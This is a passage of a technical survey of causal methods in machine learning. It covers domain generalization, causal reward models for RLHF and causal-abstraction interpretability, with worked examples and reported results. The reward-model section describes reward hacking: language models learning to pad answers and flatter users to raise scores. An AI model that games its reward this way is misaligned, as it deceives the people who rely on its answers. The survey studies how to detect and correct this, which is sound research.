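| P(Y = 1 given X = 0) | 0.20 | 0.69 |

A method that requires P(Y given X) to stay fixed will discard the symptom, and so will one that requires P(X) to stay fixed, even though the disease produces the symptom in the same way at both hospitals. Only a method that requires P(X given Y) to stay fixed will keep it.

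Suppose X is an exposure that causes the disease, with P(Y = 1 given X = 1) = 0.8 and P(Y = 1 given X = 0) = 0.2. If exposure rises from 50 to 90 per cent of patients, P(Y given X) stays the same while P(X = 1 given Y = 1) rises from 0.80 to 0.97. The method that kept the symptom would therefore discard the exposure, even though it causes the disease.

As with the survey of exercise and health, the modeller cannot tell from hospital A's data alone which way the arrow runs. Adding data from hospital B helps if the modeller can assume that the hospitals differ in only one way, either in how common the disease is or in how common the exposure is.

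A model that keeps the symptom as a predictor must still adjust its predictions using an estimate of how common the disease is at the new hospital. Without this adjustment, a model trained at hospital A would give a patient without the symptom a 20 per cent chance of disease, when the true figure at hospital B is 69 per cent.

### What happens when the method and graph don't match

Wang and Veitch used a simulation with two binary features to test the effect of a mismatch. The first feature agrees with the label 75 per cent of the time in every domain. The second agrees 80 to 95 per cent of the time in the four training domains but only 10 per cent in the test domain. Label frequencies also vary between the training domains.

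When the label caused both features, IRM failed to ignore the second one. Wang and Veitch's reported scores imply that its predictor was about 42 per cent accurate in the test domain, whereas the first feature alone would give 75 per cent. A variant of IRM that first reweights the data, so that each label is equally common in every domain, reached 75 per cent. When they changed the simulation so that the first feature caused the label, plain IRM succeeded, but the reweighted variant was useless because it gave every case a score of zero.

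Practitioners often reweight unbalanced labels without thinking of it as a causal assumption. In the original test problem, both labels were equally common in every domain, so either direction of the arrow could explain the data. Both methods worked, so the test could not have revealed the difference between them.

In *Invariant and Transportable Representations for Anti-Causal Domain Shifts*, Jiang and Veitch (2022) built ACTIR, a method for the anti-causal family. It learns a stable predictor and a correction it can retune in each new domain. The anti-causal graph implies that these should be unrelated among cases with the same label, and ACTIR trains them to be so. Jiang and Veitch compared it with IRM and ordinary training, using simulated data and images of handwritten digits whose colour is a misleading clue. They also created a counterexample in which the stable feature causes the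 label and directly influences the unstable feature, so the two features stay related even among cases with the same label.

| Accuracy in the test domain (%) | Ordinary training | IRM | ACTIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated data that fit the graph | 10.0 | 74.9 | 74.8 |
| The same, after 10 labelled examples | 11.6 | 74.3 | 89.3 |
| Coloured digits | 28.2 | 60.0 | 70.3 |
| Simulated data that violate the graph | 11.6 | 69.6 | 43.5 |
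| The same, after 10 labelled examples | 11.6 | 69.6 | 64.2 |

On data that fit the graph, ACTIR performs as well as IRM at first and better once it has ten labelled examples from the new domain. IRM performs better on the data that violate the graph, both with and without those examples.

Nobody can look up the true graph for real data. On tissue images from a hospital absent from the training data, ACTIR detected tumours with 77.7 per cent accuracy, compared with 71.6 for IRM and 70.8 for ordinary training. Jiang and Veitch take such results to suggest that the anti-causal graph suits many image problems. That seems plausible for tumours, which cause what the image shows, but good accuracy is weak evidence for a graph. On another set of images, ACTIR did worse than ordinary training when the new domain consisted of sketches. Jiang and Veitch suspect that the training domains were not diverse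 enough.

*Data augmentation* works for all three families, at least in theory. The developer trains on altered copies of each input, such as brighter and darker versions of a photograph. Wang and Veitch prove that this recovers the best stable predictor if the alterations affect only the spurious factors and cover every value they could take. The developer still needs causal knowledge to choose the alterations. Changing the lighting in a retinal photograph is harmless, but changing the colour of a bird may turn it into a different species.

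### Do causal features work better on real data?

In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024), the researchers tested the promise on 16 prediction tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. The data were tables with interpretable columns such as age and income, so the researchers could consult existing research on what causes what. They sorted the features themselves, with advice from published studies, government institutions and a medical practitioner, into overlapping groups:

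- *Causal* features almost certainly influence the target, and it is hard to argue that the target influences them.
- *Arguably causal* features include all the causal ones, those that may both influence the target and be influenced by it, and those that plausibly influence it.
- *Anti-causal* features are almost certainly effects of the target.

The diabetes task had 25 features and used racial groups as domains. Four features were classed as causal, including education, sex and past smoking. A wider set of 17 arguably causal features included those four and others such as obesity, diet and exercise, which were only arguably causal because people change their habits after a diagnosis. Six features, including high blood pressure and heart disease, were classed as anti-causal.

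The researchers then trained 42,000 models, from decision trees to neural networks, on the different sets of features. They selected the best models by their accuracy in the original domains and tested them in a new one. Within the margin of error:

- Using every feature gave the highest accuracy in both the original and the new domain, in all 16 tasks.
- The arguably causal features did better than the causal ones, in all 16 tasks.
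- In seven tasks, models restricted to causal features often did little more than predict the most common answer.
- Accuracy fell significantly less in the new domain for models with every feature than for models with causal features in seven tasks. The causal features had the smaller fall in only one task, hospital deaths, by predicting the most common answer.
- Adding anti-causal features to causal ones improved accuracy in the new domain in all five tasks that had them.

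IRM and similar methods, which are designed to find invariant features, did not improve on ordinary models trained on the arguably causal features in any of the eight tasks where the researchers could run them. Invariant causal prediction found no causes in five of six tasks.

Because the results depend on how the features were sorted, Nastl and Hardt trained another 468,000 models to check the sorting. They removed each causal feature in turn, added each remaining feature in turn to the arguably causal set, and tried 500 random subsets of features per task. Almost none of these sets did better than using every feature. The exception was a task about whether a student would answer a question correctly, where some smaller sets did better. All of those sets left out the skill that the question tested, such as rounding, which is one of the clearest causes in the study.

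These checks make it unlikely that one misclassified feature explains the result. They are weaker evidence against several errors at once, since even the 25 diabetes features have more than 33 million possible subsets. Still, the random subsets give no sign that the researchers missed a better selection.

Nastl and Hardt don't think their findings contradict the theory, which assumes that the data include every direct cause and that the new domain differs only through interventions on the features. The theory also guarantees the best result only in the worst case, when those interventions may be arbitrarily large, so a predictor that uses every feature can do much better after a mild change. They conclude that these assumptions are unlikely to hold in data like theirs and that advocates of causal methods should find real datasets where the methods work. They also cite Cartwright's view that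 causal regularities often hold more narrowly than people suppose. For example, smaller classes improved teaching outcomes in Tennessee but had much less effect in California.

### Were the causal features stable?

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, reply that many of the features labelled causal were unstable. They examined three tasks with especially large gaps between the two kinds of predictor: income, public health coverage and voting. In the income task, place of birth and race were labelled causal, but their relationship with income changed a lot between domains, while that of many non-causal features hardly changed. They conclude that the original researchers either misidentified the causes or lacked data on confounders. A real cause can also look unstable if other causes are missing, because the invariance that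 Peters and colleagues rely on holds only for the complete set of causes.

To show when causal features do predict better, they generated data from y = ax + s(b·r) + noise, where x is the "causal" feature and r is a list of "non-causal" ones. Using every feature worked better when s was 1 in both training and testing, but using x alone worked better when s changed to −1 in testing. However, r is an input to y in this equation just as x is, so the experiment shows the value of stable features more than that of causal ones.

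The reply helps explain why the causal features lost, but it doesn't show that choosing causes achieves its purpose, which was to identify stable features before seeing the new domain. Nastl and Hardt had interpretable variables, a large literature and expert advice, and many of the features they chose still turned out to be unstable. A modeller with several training domains could check each feature for stability first, but then the check would identify the stable features instead of the causal graph.

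A second reply is that hidden confounders are responsible. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) considers a hidden variable U that influences both the features and the target. If the distribution of U differs between domains, then P(X), P(Y), P(Y given X) and P(X given Y) can all change. The relationship between the features and the target stays fixed among cases with the same value of U, but nobody can check this without observing U. This case falls outside the three families because Wang and Veitch assume that no hidden variable confounds the target and the stable part of the input.

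Reddy and colleagues illustrate the problem with simulated data in which Y rises with X inside every domain but falls with X when the domains are pooled. Ordinary regression learns the wrong direction, and IRM behaves similarly. Giving the model a summary of each domain, such as the average of X, recovers the right direction, and adding a feature that carries information about U improves the predictions further. A feature that doesn't cause the target can therefore still help prediction in a new domain if it carries information about an unmeasured cause. This would explain why adding non-causal features helped in the 16 tasks, and it is a reason not to delete a feature just because the graph has no arrow from it to the target.

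### When a few examples from the new domain are available

A modeller often has some labelled data from the new domain, but not enough to train a good model from scratch. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) studies when an incomplete causal graph helps in this situation. Its example is a simplified model of skin cancer with two causes and two symptoms. The target Y is the sum of the causes plus noise, and each symptom is Y plus noise. Every noise term has variance 1. In the new domain, both causes and one symptom shift up by t, while the other symptom is still Y plus noise.

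Predicting Y from the causes alone gives an average squared error of 1. Each symptom is another equally accurate measurement of Y, so adding the stable symptom cuts the error to 1/2, and adding both cuts it to 1/3 if nothing shifts. A model that uses the causes and both symptoms gives the unstable symptom a weight of 1/3, so a shift of t in that symptom moves the model's predictions by t/3 and adds t²/9 to the error.

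| Average squared error in the new domain | t = 0 | t = 1 | t = 2 | t = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causes only | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Causes and the stable symptom | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| All four features | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.78 | 1.33 |

Using every feature is best until t reaches about 1.2, and it beats using only the causes until t reaches about 2.4. So a modeller who keeps only the causes loses accuracy unless the shift is large, which fits what Nastl and Hardt found. Invariant causal prediction can do even worse. If the training data come from two domains that differ only in the first cause, it selects only that cause, and the resulting predictor's error grows without limit as the second cause shifts.

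A modeller who knows the graph may still not know whether the second symptom will shift, and no amount of data from the old domain can settle this. The modeller can train one predictor for each set of features that might be stable, then use labelled examples from the new domain to choose among them or combine them. For linear regression, Kostin and colleagues prove that the number of examples needed is roughly proportional to 1/Δ, where Δ is the difference in error between the good predictors and the bad ones. With two candidates and fewer examples than this, no algorithm can reliably match the better one. Their procedure also needs a minimum number of examples that grows with the number of features. A large shift makes the bad predictors much worse and therefore easier to reject.

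In simulations of the skin cancer example, causal knowledge mattered most when the shift was medium-sized and there were very few labelled examples. With four examples, the procedure made larger errors when it had more candidate sets to consider, but these differences shrank with eight. When the shift was small or very large, starting from every possible set of features worked about as well as starting from the correct graph.

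Kostin and colleagues also tried to predict the activity of one gene from that of nine others, in cells with many unmeasured influences. No set of genes passed the test that invariant causal prediction uses, so they had to start from all 512 possible sets, which is the same as having no causal knowledge.

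## How reward models separate quality from style

Developers often train language models to write answers that people like. Asking a person to judge every answer would be too slow, so they first train a *reward model*, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score. It learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, each with a label showing which one an annotator preferred. In the usual formulation, the probability that annotators prefer answer 1 to answer 2 is

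exp(r1) / (exp(r1) + exp(r2))

where r1 and r2 are the scores. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded preferences as likely as possible. Developers can then train a language model to write high-scoring answers, or sample several answers and keep the one with the highest score.

The labels show which answer annotators preferred, but not why. If annotators often choose the longer answer, the reward model learns to give longer answers higher scores, and the same can happen with bold text or flattery. The language model then learns to pad its answers and flatter the user. This is a form of *reward hacking*, which means raising the score without doing what the developer wanted.

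### The graph behind causal reward models

Causal reward models try to solve this by assuming a graph like this one:

content → quality → annotator's label ← style

Content features, such as accuracy, determine how good an answer is. Style features, such as length, may influence the annotator but do not affect quality. A reward model's score should therefore stay the same when only an answer's style changes. This is the same kind of requirement as counterfactual fairness, with length in place of race.

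Someone or something has to decide which features count as content. If longer answers win 70 per cent of comparisons, annotators may like length itself, or longer answers may contain more useful information. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that preference data alone can't fully determine which features are spurious. The four methods below differ mainly in who or what makes that decision.

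### Researchers name the style features

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, require the researcher to name a style feature in advance. Their method sorts answers into bins by that feature, for example by length, and adds a penalty to the training loss:

loss = preference loss + λ × (total difference between the bins' score distributions)

A large λ pushes the scores to be statistically independent of length. The unconditional penalty compares all answers across bins, while the conditional version compares preferred answers only with other preferred answers, and rejected answers only with other rejected ones. Wang and colleagues derive the unconditional version from their graph and test the conditional one as a variant.

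To test for flattery, the researchers used prompts in which the user asks a question and tentatively suggests an answer. They added "Yes, you are right." to the preferred answer 80 per cent of the time and to the rejected answer 20 per cent of the time. They then trained language models with the resulting reward models and sampled 50 answers to each test prompt. With an ordinary reward model, all 50 answers contained the phrase for 92.67 per cent of prompts. The unconditional penalty reduced this share to 62.64 per cent and the conditional one to 19.78 per cent. But the user's suggestion is always correct in the prompt template, so the phrase was true. The researchers had classed it as style and counted its disappearance as a success.

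Another of their tests used reviews, and the training data linked every positive review to a topic such as food or comedy. On restaurant reviews that didn't mention the topic, the conditional penalty raised accuracy from an average of 69 per cent to 98 per cent. On film reviews, it reduced the bias but cut accuracy from 74 to 61 per cent.

Other methods begin with a similar list. For example, *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) counts characters, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and pieces of bold text.

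### A language model names the content features

A list of style features may omit the one that a language model later exploits. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, try to avoid this by listing the content features instead. Their method, Crome, uses a language model to name the attributes that make an answer good, such as factuality and relevance. The language model then rewrites answers to be better or worse on one attribute, changing as little else as possible, and the reward model is trained to prefer the better version. Crome also pairs two answers with an unrelated question and labels them a tie, since neither answers it, which trains the reward model to ignore differences that don't affect how well the question is answered.

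Srivastava and colleagues tested Crome on RewardBench, a benchmark of answer pairs covering chat, safety and reasoning. Crome ranked 87.84 per cent of pairs correctly, compared with 81.22 for an ordinary reward model and 82.54 for RRM, an earlier method that also adds artificial pairs. Crome also did better on 21 of 23 types of changes meant to preserve an answer's meaning, such as paraphrasing it or adding irrelevant code. When a weaker language model named the attributes and wrote the new answers, Crome scored 85.15 per cent on RewardBench.

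The theory behind Crome assumes that content never influences style. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that this can fail, since making an answer clearer may also make it longer. Crome's tied pairs help, because the original and rewritten answers should get the same score when neither fits the question. In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee also create artificial pairs, specifically to separate content from wordiness.

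### Annotators' labels do the sorting

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents CausalRM, a method that splits the reward model's internal representation of an answer into a content part and a style part without anyone having to name features. Only the content part affects the score. A separate predictor predicts the annotators' preferences from the style part, and training adjusts the split to make those predictions fail. Further penalties limit how much information each part can hold.

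The annotators' labels therefore determine what counts as content. CausalRM was 70.1 per cent accurate on pairs of maths solutions, compared with 67.9 per cent for an ordinary reward model. On maths datasets it hadn't trained on, the figures were 85.6 and 83.0 per cent.

If annotators like length for its own sake, length predicts their preferences, and this way of sorting should treat it as content. In one experiment, Yang and colleagues added "Sure, here is the response:" to 80 per cent of the preferred answers and 20 per cent of the rejected ones in a set of dialogues. A rule that picks the answer with the phrase, and guesses if both or neither have it, would match 80 per cent of the training labels. None of the reward models did that well on the unaltered dialogues, so the sorting should have treated the phrase as content too.

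Yet when the researchers added the phrase at random to the test answers, CausalRM's accuracy fell by only 1.7 points, to 70.6 per cent, while the ordinary reward model's fell by 11.4 points. The limits on information seem to matter, since CausalRM's accuracy was only 46.0 per cent without them, but it isn't clear why they remove a misleading clue instead of a useful one. Yang and colleagues prove that the content part can be recovered under certain conditions, but their method assumes that content and style are separable.

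### Content means what reflects the prompt

*Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) defines style features as independent of the prompt. In its causal graph, an answer has two causes, the intention behind the prompt and these style features. The paper's method, CARP, trains a decoder to reconstruct a numerical representation of the prompt from the answer. A small reconstruction error suggests that the answer addresses the prompt. CARP uses this error when training the reward model, which in theory has the same effect as subtracting a multiple of the error from the score.

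The decoder's error was smaller for the original answer than for a longer or more flattering rewrite in 87.7 per cent of 300 cases. But it was smaller for the answer people preferred than for the one they rejected only 48.7 per cent of the time, which is about chance. Lu and colleagues take this as evidence that the decoder adds something to the annotators' judgements instead of copying them. It also means that knowing whether an answer stays on topic barely helps to identify the better of two real answers.

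With CARP, accuracy on RewardBench rose from 83.22 to 86.83 per cent, though accuracy on its safety questions fell from 89.73 to 88.24. Lu and colleagues explain that the right response to a harmful request is often a refusal, which the decoder treats as off topic. They switch the correction off for extreme cases, which make up about 7 per cent of the training data. They also warn that CARP may reward answers that are on topic but false.

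### Two side effects or four

Suppose a patient asks about the side effects of a drug. Some answers list two and others list four, all of them real. Each side effect takes ten words to describe, and half the answers of each kind also contain 20 words of padding. The true graph is

quality ← side effects listed → length ← padding

If the modeller classes length as style, a correction for length will also remove some of the content. In the table, true quality is the number of side effects, and two corrections are shown. The first subtracts 0.05 points per word, the slope of the best-fit straight line for quality against length. The second makes the score fully independent of length.

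| Answer | Words | True quality | Length subtracted | Independent of length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two side effects | 20 | 2 | 1 | same for all |
| Two side effects, padded | 40 | 2 | 0 | same for all |
| Four side effects | 40 | 4 | 2 | same for all |
| Four side effects, padded | 60 | 4 | 1 | same for all |

After the subtraction, an answer that lists two side effects ties with a padded answer that lists four. If one of the missing side effects is liver damage, the patient would be much better off with the padded answer.

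Requiring scores to be fully independent of length is worse. All the 20-word answers are of the same kind, so they all get the same score. The scores at 40 and 60 words must have the same distribution as those at 20 words, so every answer gets that score, and the reward model can no longer distinguish answers with two side effects from answers with four.

Wang and colleagues' unconditional penalty would do this at full strength. Their conditional penalty could avoid it if every comparison were between an answer that mentions two side effects and one that mentions four, and annotators always chose the one with four. Every preferred answer would then deserve a score of 4 and every rejected answer a score of 2, regardless of length.

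With Crome, the result depends on which attributes the language model names. If it names completeness, the reward model will learn that leaving out side effects makes an answer worse. If it names only factuality and relevance, both answers may look equally good, and the artificial pairs won't teach the difference. CausalRM can keep the difference if annotators prefer fuller answers, but if they like padding, it may keep that preference too. With CARP's decoder, both answers could count as on topic, and so could an answer that invents a fifth side effect.

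The modeller could correct the graph by classing padding, rather than length, as style. But measuring padding requires knowing which words add something useful, which is much of what the reward model was supposed to learn.

### Would the tests detect the error?

Corrections for length seem to go too far in practice. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school maths problems. Each problem had a concise correct answer, a wordy correct answer and a wrong answer about as long as the concise one. An older model favoured wordy answers. Several newer ones, whose developers had curated the training data to remove that preference, penalised wordy answers instead and could rank a concise wrong answer above a wordy correct one. Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) had observed in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* that methods for removing length bias often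 overcorrect.

Fein and colleagues could detect the error because they knew which answers were correct, whatever their length. A test that measures only the feature targeted in training cannot detect such an error. For example, *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) treats a flatter curve of score against length as a sign of success, but the useless score in the last column of the side-effects example would also produce a perfectly flat curve.

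Yang and colleagues also report a flat curve, but they have better evidence too. When they changed the final answers in maths solutions, CausalRM's scores changed more than those of other reward models. A language model they trained with CausalRM solved 74.0 per cent of test problems, compared with 67.8 per cent for one trained with an ordinary reward model. These checks could reveal lost content in mathematics, where a solution has a definite answer, but they could not show whether a medical answer is complete.

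RewardBench is a more independent test for Crome and CARP, since its answer pairs don't come from either method's way of sorting features. But it would reveal the side-effects error only if enough of its pairs depended on completeness. The average score can also hide losses, as it did with CARP's loss on safety.

Lamparth and colleagues prove a more general limit on benchmarks that use a fixed set of answers. A correction that works, one that replaces one bias with another, and one that removes real quality can all get the same results, even if the benchmark includes the true quality of every answer. This is possible because a language model trained with the corrected scores writes new answers, which depend partly on the model the developer started with.

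In one experiment, researchers subtracted a length penalty from a reward model's scores while training a small language model. Average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens (words or pieces of words), as intended, and accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. But accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56 to 41 per cent, and the model expressed more confidence in its answers.

They also retested a published method for correcting length bias. Across all prompts, it cut the average correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same prompt, four of the five reward models now tended to score shorter answers higher, and in three of them the correlation with length was stronger than before the correction.

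Lamparth and colleagues recommend using the corrected reward model to train a language model or select its answers, then measuring the quality of the results and any change in other style features, such as confidence and flattery. None of the 30 published works they surveyed reported enough of this evidence to show that a correction had worked. Even this check could miss a shift to a bias that the researchers didn't think to measure.

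## How interpretability tests a graph the researcher proposes

A reward model can rank answers correctly for reasons nobody has checked. In *mechanistic interpretability*, researchers try to work out the algorithm a neural network uses to produce its outputs. Here the causal graph describes the network's own computation, so researchers can test it by intervening on the network directly. But they still have to propose a simple, high-level graph and match its nodes to parts of the network's activity.

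### The equality task

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, trained a small network on a task that psychologists use to study reasoning about relations. The input consists of four items, a, b, c and d, and the question is whether (a = b) is the same as (c = d). The answer is true if both pairs match or if neither does. One way to solve the task is to check each pair and then compare the results:

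a, b → left → answer ← right ← c, d

"Left" records whether a = b, "right" records whether c = d, and the answer is true if left and right agree. The network might use some other method, but its ordinary answers wouldn't reveal this, because every correct method gives the same answers.

A researcher can distinguish some methods with an *interchange intervention*. The researcher runs the network on a *base* input and a *source* input, then reruns the base input, replacing the activity that supposedly represents one node with the corresponding activity from the source run. Making the same swap in the graph gives the output the network should produce if the graph is correct.

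Suppose the base input is 3, 3, 5, 6 and the source input is 1, 2, 4, 4. In the source run, left is false and right is true. The graph makes these predictions for the base run:

| Copied from the source | Left | Right | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | true | false | false |
| Right | true | true | true |
| Left | false | false | true |
| Both | false | true | false |

Copying "right" is a good test because the correct answer is false for both inputs, so a network that outputs true afterward can't be repeating an earlier answer. A true output also rules out some rival graphs. If the copied activity held only the value of c, the base run would continue as if the input were 3, 3, 4, 6, and the output would be false.

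*Interchange-intervention accuracy* is the share of swaps for which the network and the graph give the same output:

accuracy = matching outputs / pairs of base and source inputs tried

If true and false are equally common, guessing scores about 50 per cent.

A high-level graph is a *causal abstraction* of a network if it correctly predicts the effects of interventions inside the network. In the strict version, this must hold for every input and every intervention i that has a counterpart in the graph:

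T(state of the network after i) = state of the graph after T(i)

T translates the network's activity, and interventions on it, into values of the graph's nodes. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) illustrates the definition with an equality-task network built by hand, whose designers knew in advance which neurons stood for which node. Researchers studying a trained network have to find this out, and they usually settle for high accuracy on a sample of swaps.

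### Searching for the alignment map

Earlier methods assumed that each node had its own group of neurons. Geiger and colleagues show how this can fail, using a tiny network that computes "x1 and x2", where 1 means true and 0 means false. It has two hidden neurons:

h1 = 0.94 x1 − 0.34 x2

h2 = 0.34 x1 + 0.94 x2

The network outputs true if h1 + h2 is greater than 1.8. The sum is 1.88 when both inputs are 1 and at most 1.28 otherwise, so the network is always right.

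Suppose a researcher guesses that h1 stands for x1, and tests this with base input (0, 1) and source input (1, 1). If the guess is right, copying h1 from the source run into the base run should make the network act as if both inputs were true. But h1 is 0.60 in the source run and h2 is 0.94 in the base run, which add up to 1.54, so the network outputs false. The guess was wrong because the network spreads x1 across both neurons. Rotating the pair (h1, h2) back by 20 degrees recovers x1 and x2 exactly, and if the researcher swaps the rotated coordinates instead of the neurons, every prediction is correct.

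The function that rewrites a network's activity in new coordinates, and so says which part stands for which node, is the *alignment map*. (The name has nothing to do with AI alignment.) Geiger and colleagues' method, *distributed alignment search*, finds a suitable rotation by training:

1. The researcher chooses a high-level graph, a layer of the network and the number of coordinates that will stand for each node.
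2. The program runs the network on a base and a source input and rotates the activity in that layer.
3. It copies the chosen coordinates from the source to the base, reverses the rotation and lets the base run finish.
4. It compares the output with the graph's prediction and adjusts the rotation to bring the two closer. The network itself doesn't change.
5. After many such pairs, the researcher measures accuracy on new ones.

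The search found a rotation with 100 per cent accuracy for the equality network. It also reached 100 per cent on a language model trained to judge whether one sentence implies another, where the sentences differed by a single word, such as "dog" in one and "mammal" in the other. The graph proposed for the language model had a node for whether the first word implies the second. But the activity aligned with that node could be split into separate representations of the two words, so the model was apparently storing the words there rather than the relation between them. The activity for "left" and "right" in the equality network could not be split this way.

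A perfect score can therefore leave it unclear what the copied activity represents. In the equality example, copying c and d as separate values changes the base input to 3, 3, 4, 4, which gives the same answer as copying "right". The search also trains the alignment map to match the researcher's graph, so a high score depends partly on what the map can construct.

### Any network, any algorithm

The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the alignment map to be a rotation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map can be any reversible function, every algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of every network that performs it. The theorem covers interchange interventions and has five conditions:

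- The possible inputs form a list, even if it is infinitely long, as finite texts do.
- No two inputs produce the same activity in any layer.
- In every layer, each possible output results from some pattern of activity.
- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to give every node in the graph its own, with at least one to spare in each layer.
- The network performs the task correctly.

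The equality task illustrates the proof. Since each input produces unique activity, a sufficiently complicated map can recover 3, 3, 5, 6 from the base run. It can then compute that left is true and right is false, write these values into two coordinates, and use the rest to record the input. When the researcher copies "right" from the source, both coordinates are true. The map must turn them back into network activity. By the third condition, some pattern of activity makes the network output true, so the map can use that pattern. The proof repeats this construction layer by layer.

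The map itself has performed the computation that the graph attributes to the network. It compared the items and produced network activity that would lead to the predicted answer. A map can do the same for any other graph that solves the task, including one unrelated to the network's own method.

To test whether such maps can be learned in practice, Sutter and colleagues repeated the equality experiment with small neural networks as alignment maps. With rotations, accuracy fell sharply in the third layer, which might suggest that the network no longer stored "left" and "right" there. With the more flexible maps, accuracy was almost perfect in every layer. The most flexible map reached over 80 per cent accuracy even on untrained networks with random weights.

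The second task was *indirect object identification*, in which a language model must complete a sentence such as "Ana and Ben went to the market, and Ben gave a peach to" with "Ana". The proposed graph has a node for the order in which the names appear. Flexible maps reached 100 per cent accuracy on language models with random weights. They also fitted the graph to two small trained models that had never learned the task, although less accurately than to the random ones. These experiments go further than the theorem, which assumes that the network can perform the task.

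The results mean that a high score is uninformative unless the researcher limits the map. The right limit depends on how networks store information, which is part of what interpretability researchers are trying to discover. A map can still be hard to find, however. For the equality task, Sutter and colleagues also tried a graph in which the network stores the first item, and even the flexible map stayed at about 50 per cent, probably because the map was too small.

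### Several graphs for one network

Ambiguity can also arise without a complicated map. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks on simple logical functions, using networks small enough that they could list every candidate explanation. They found several circuits (parts of the network) that reproduced a network's behaviour, and several interpretations of a single circuit. Several algorithms passed the causal tests for the same network, and one algorithm could match different parts of it.

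The situation resembles the equivalence classes of ordinary causal graphs, although here the researchers could intervene as much as they liked. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) attributes much of the problem to *overdetermination*, where a network contains several mechanisms that are each sufficient to produce the same behaviour. More data about that behaviour won't distinguish these mechanisms, but more targeted interventions might.

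Some of the ambiguity is harmless. A network may store one concept in a block of several coordinates, and two researchers may describe that block using different axes. Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, prove that the choice of axes doesn't change the predicted effect of overwriting the whole block. Mixing coordinates from different blocks is riskier. Suppose the binary variables x1 and x2 stand for separate concepts, and a new description replaces x1 with a coordinate that records whether x1 and x2 differ. Setting x1 to 0 then means copying x2 into the new coordinate, so the intervention on one concept depends on the value of the other.

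The title of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The paper recommends a similar check for interpretability methods, running them on a network with random weights. A flexible alignment map fails this check on indirect object identification because it scores perfectly on both a trained model and a random one. Passing would still not show which of several mechanisms the trained network uses.

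### Restricting the map

One reply to Sutter and colleagues' theorem is to allow only rotations or other linear maps, which can't carry out the construction in the proof. Their results give this some support. As one language model learned indirect object identification, the linear map's accuracy rose roughly as the model's performance did, while a large non-linear map was almost perfect throughout training. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but say they can't formally justify preferring linear maps. The linear map also sometimes scored higher than the model itself, however.

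Whether linear maps are enough depends on how networks store concepts. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports non-linear representations in small networks trained to repeat sequences or play the board game Othello, but no known case of a causal variable stored non-linearly in a pretrained large language model. Researchers partly disagree about what counts as non-linear storage. Sutter and colleagues cite the finding that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle as an example, while *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* treats the same line of work as evidence of linear features that need more than one dimension.

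Even linear maps can produce false positives. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine adding one neuron to an ordinary English language model. The neuron records whether the subject of a sentence is male or female, but it has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect anything. The model also has a direction in its activity that controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. A researcher then proposes an absurd graph in which the subject's gender determines the verb's number, so that "the man" takes "is" and "the woman" takes "are".

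To see how this graph can appear to work, suppose the gender neuron is −3 for men and 3 for women, while the number direction is −1 for singular subjects and 1 for plural ones. The alignment map rotates the activity by 45 degrees, so one new coordinate lies halfway between the gender and number directions. Copying this coordinate from a sentence about a woman into one about a man splits the difference of 6 in the gender neuron equally between the two directions, so each rises by 3.

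| | Gender neuron | Number direction | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base: "the man" | −3 | −1 | is |
| Source: "the woman" | 3 | −1 | is |
| Base after the swap | 0 | 2 | are |

The output changes as the absurd graph predicts, even though gender never influences the verb when the model runs normally. The researchers call this a *parasite feature*. They used linear maps slightly more flexible than rotations and found parasite features in pretrained language models, in both grammatical agreement and two-digit addition.

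Deciding which features are parasites takes some judgement because, as the researchers admit, it is hard to define when two directions in a network operate independently. In an earlier dispute over interventions that activate normally dormant pathways, some researchers argued that such interventions aren't inherently a problem. But the gender example is hard to defend as a description of how the model works, and English speakers can see that the graph is wrong. If the graph described how a model plans or deceives, perhaps nobody would know enough to object.

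### New inputs, mixed graphs and learned graphs

A second reply is to test the map on cases unlike those used to train it. When Sutter and colleagues trained a flexible map for indirect object identification on one set of names and tested it on another, accuracy was low, apparently because the map had memorised facts about particular names. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a public benchmark that includes this kind of test, with some names and objects kept in a private test set. It also fixes the source input for each base input, so researchers can't choose swaps that favour their own method. On this benchmark, distributed alignment search was the best method for locating the variables of a proposed graph. Features from *sparse autoencoders*, which represent activity as a combination of many features with only a few active at a time, were no better than ordinary neurons.

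Testing on new inputs is a good defence against memorisation, but it may not expose a parasite feature. The gender neuron would respond to "the queen" as reliably as to "the woman", so the false graph could keep predicting correctly.

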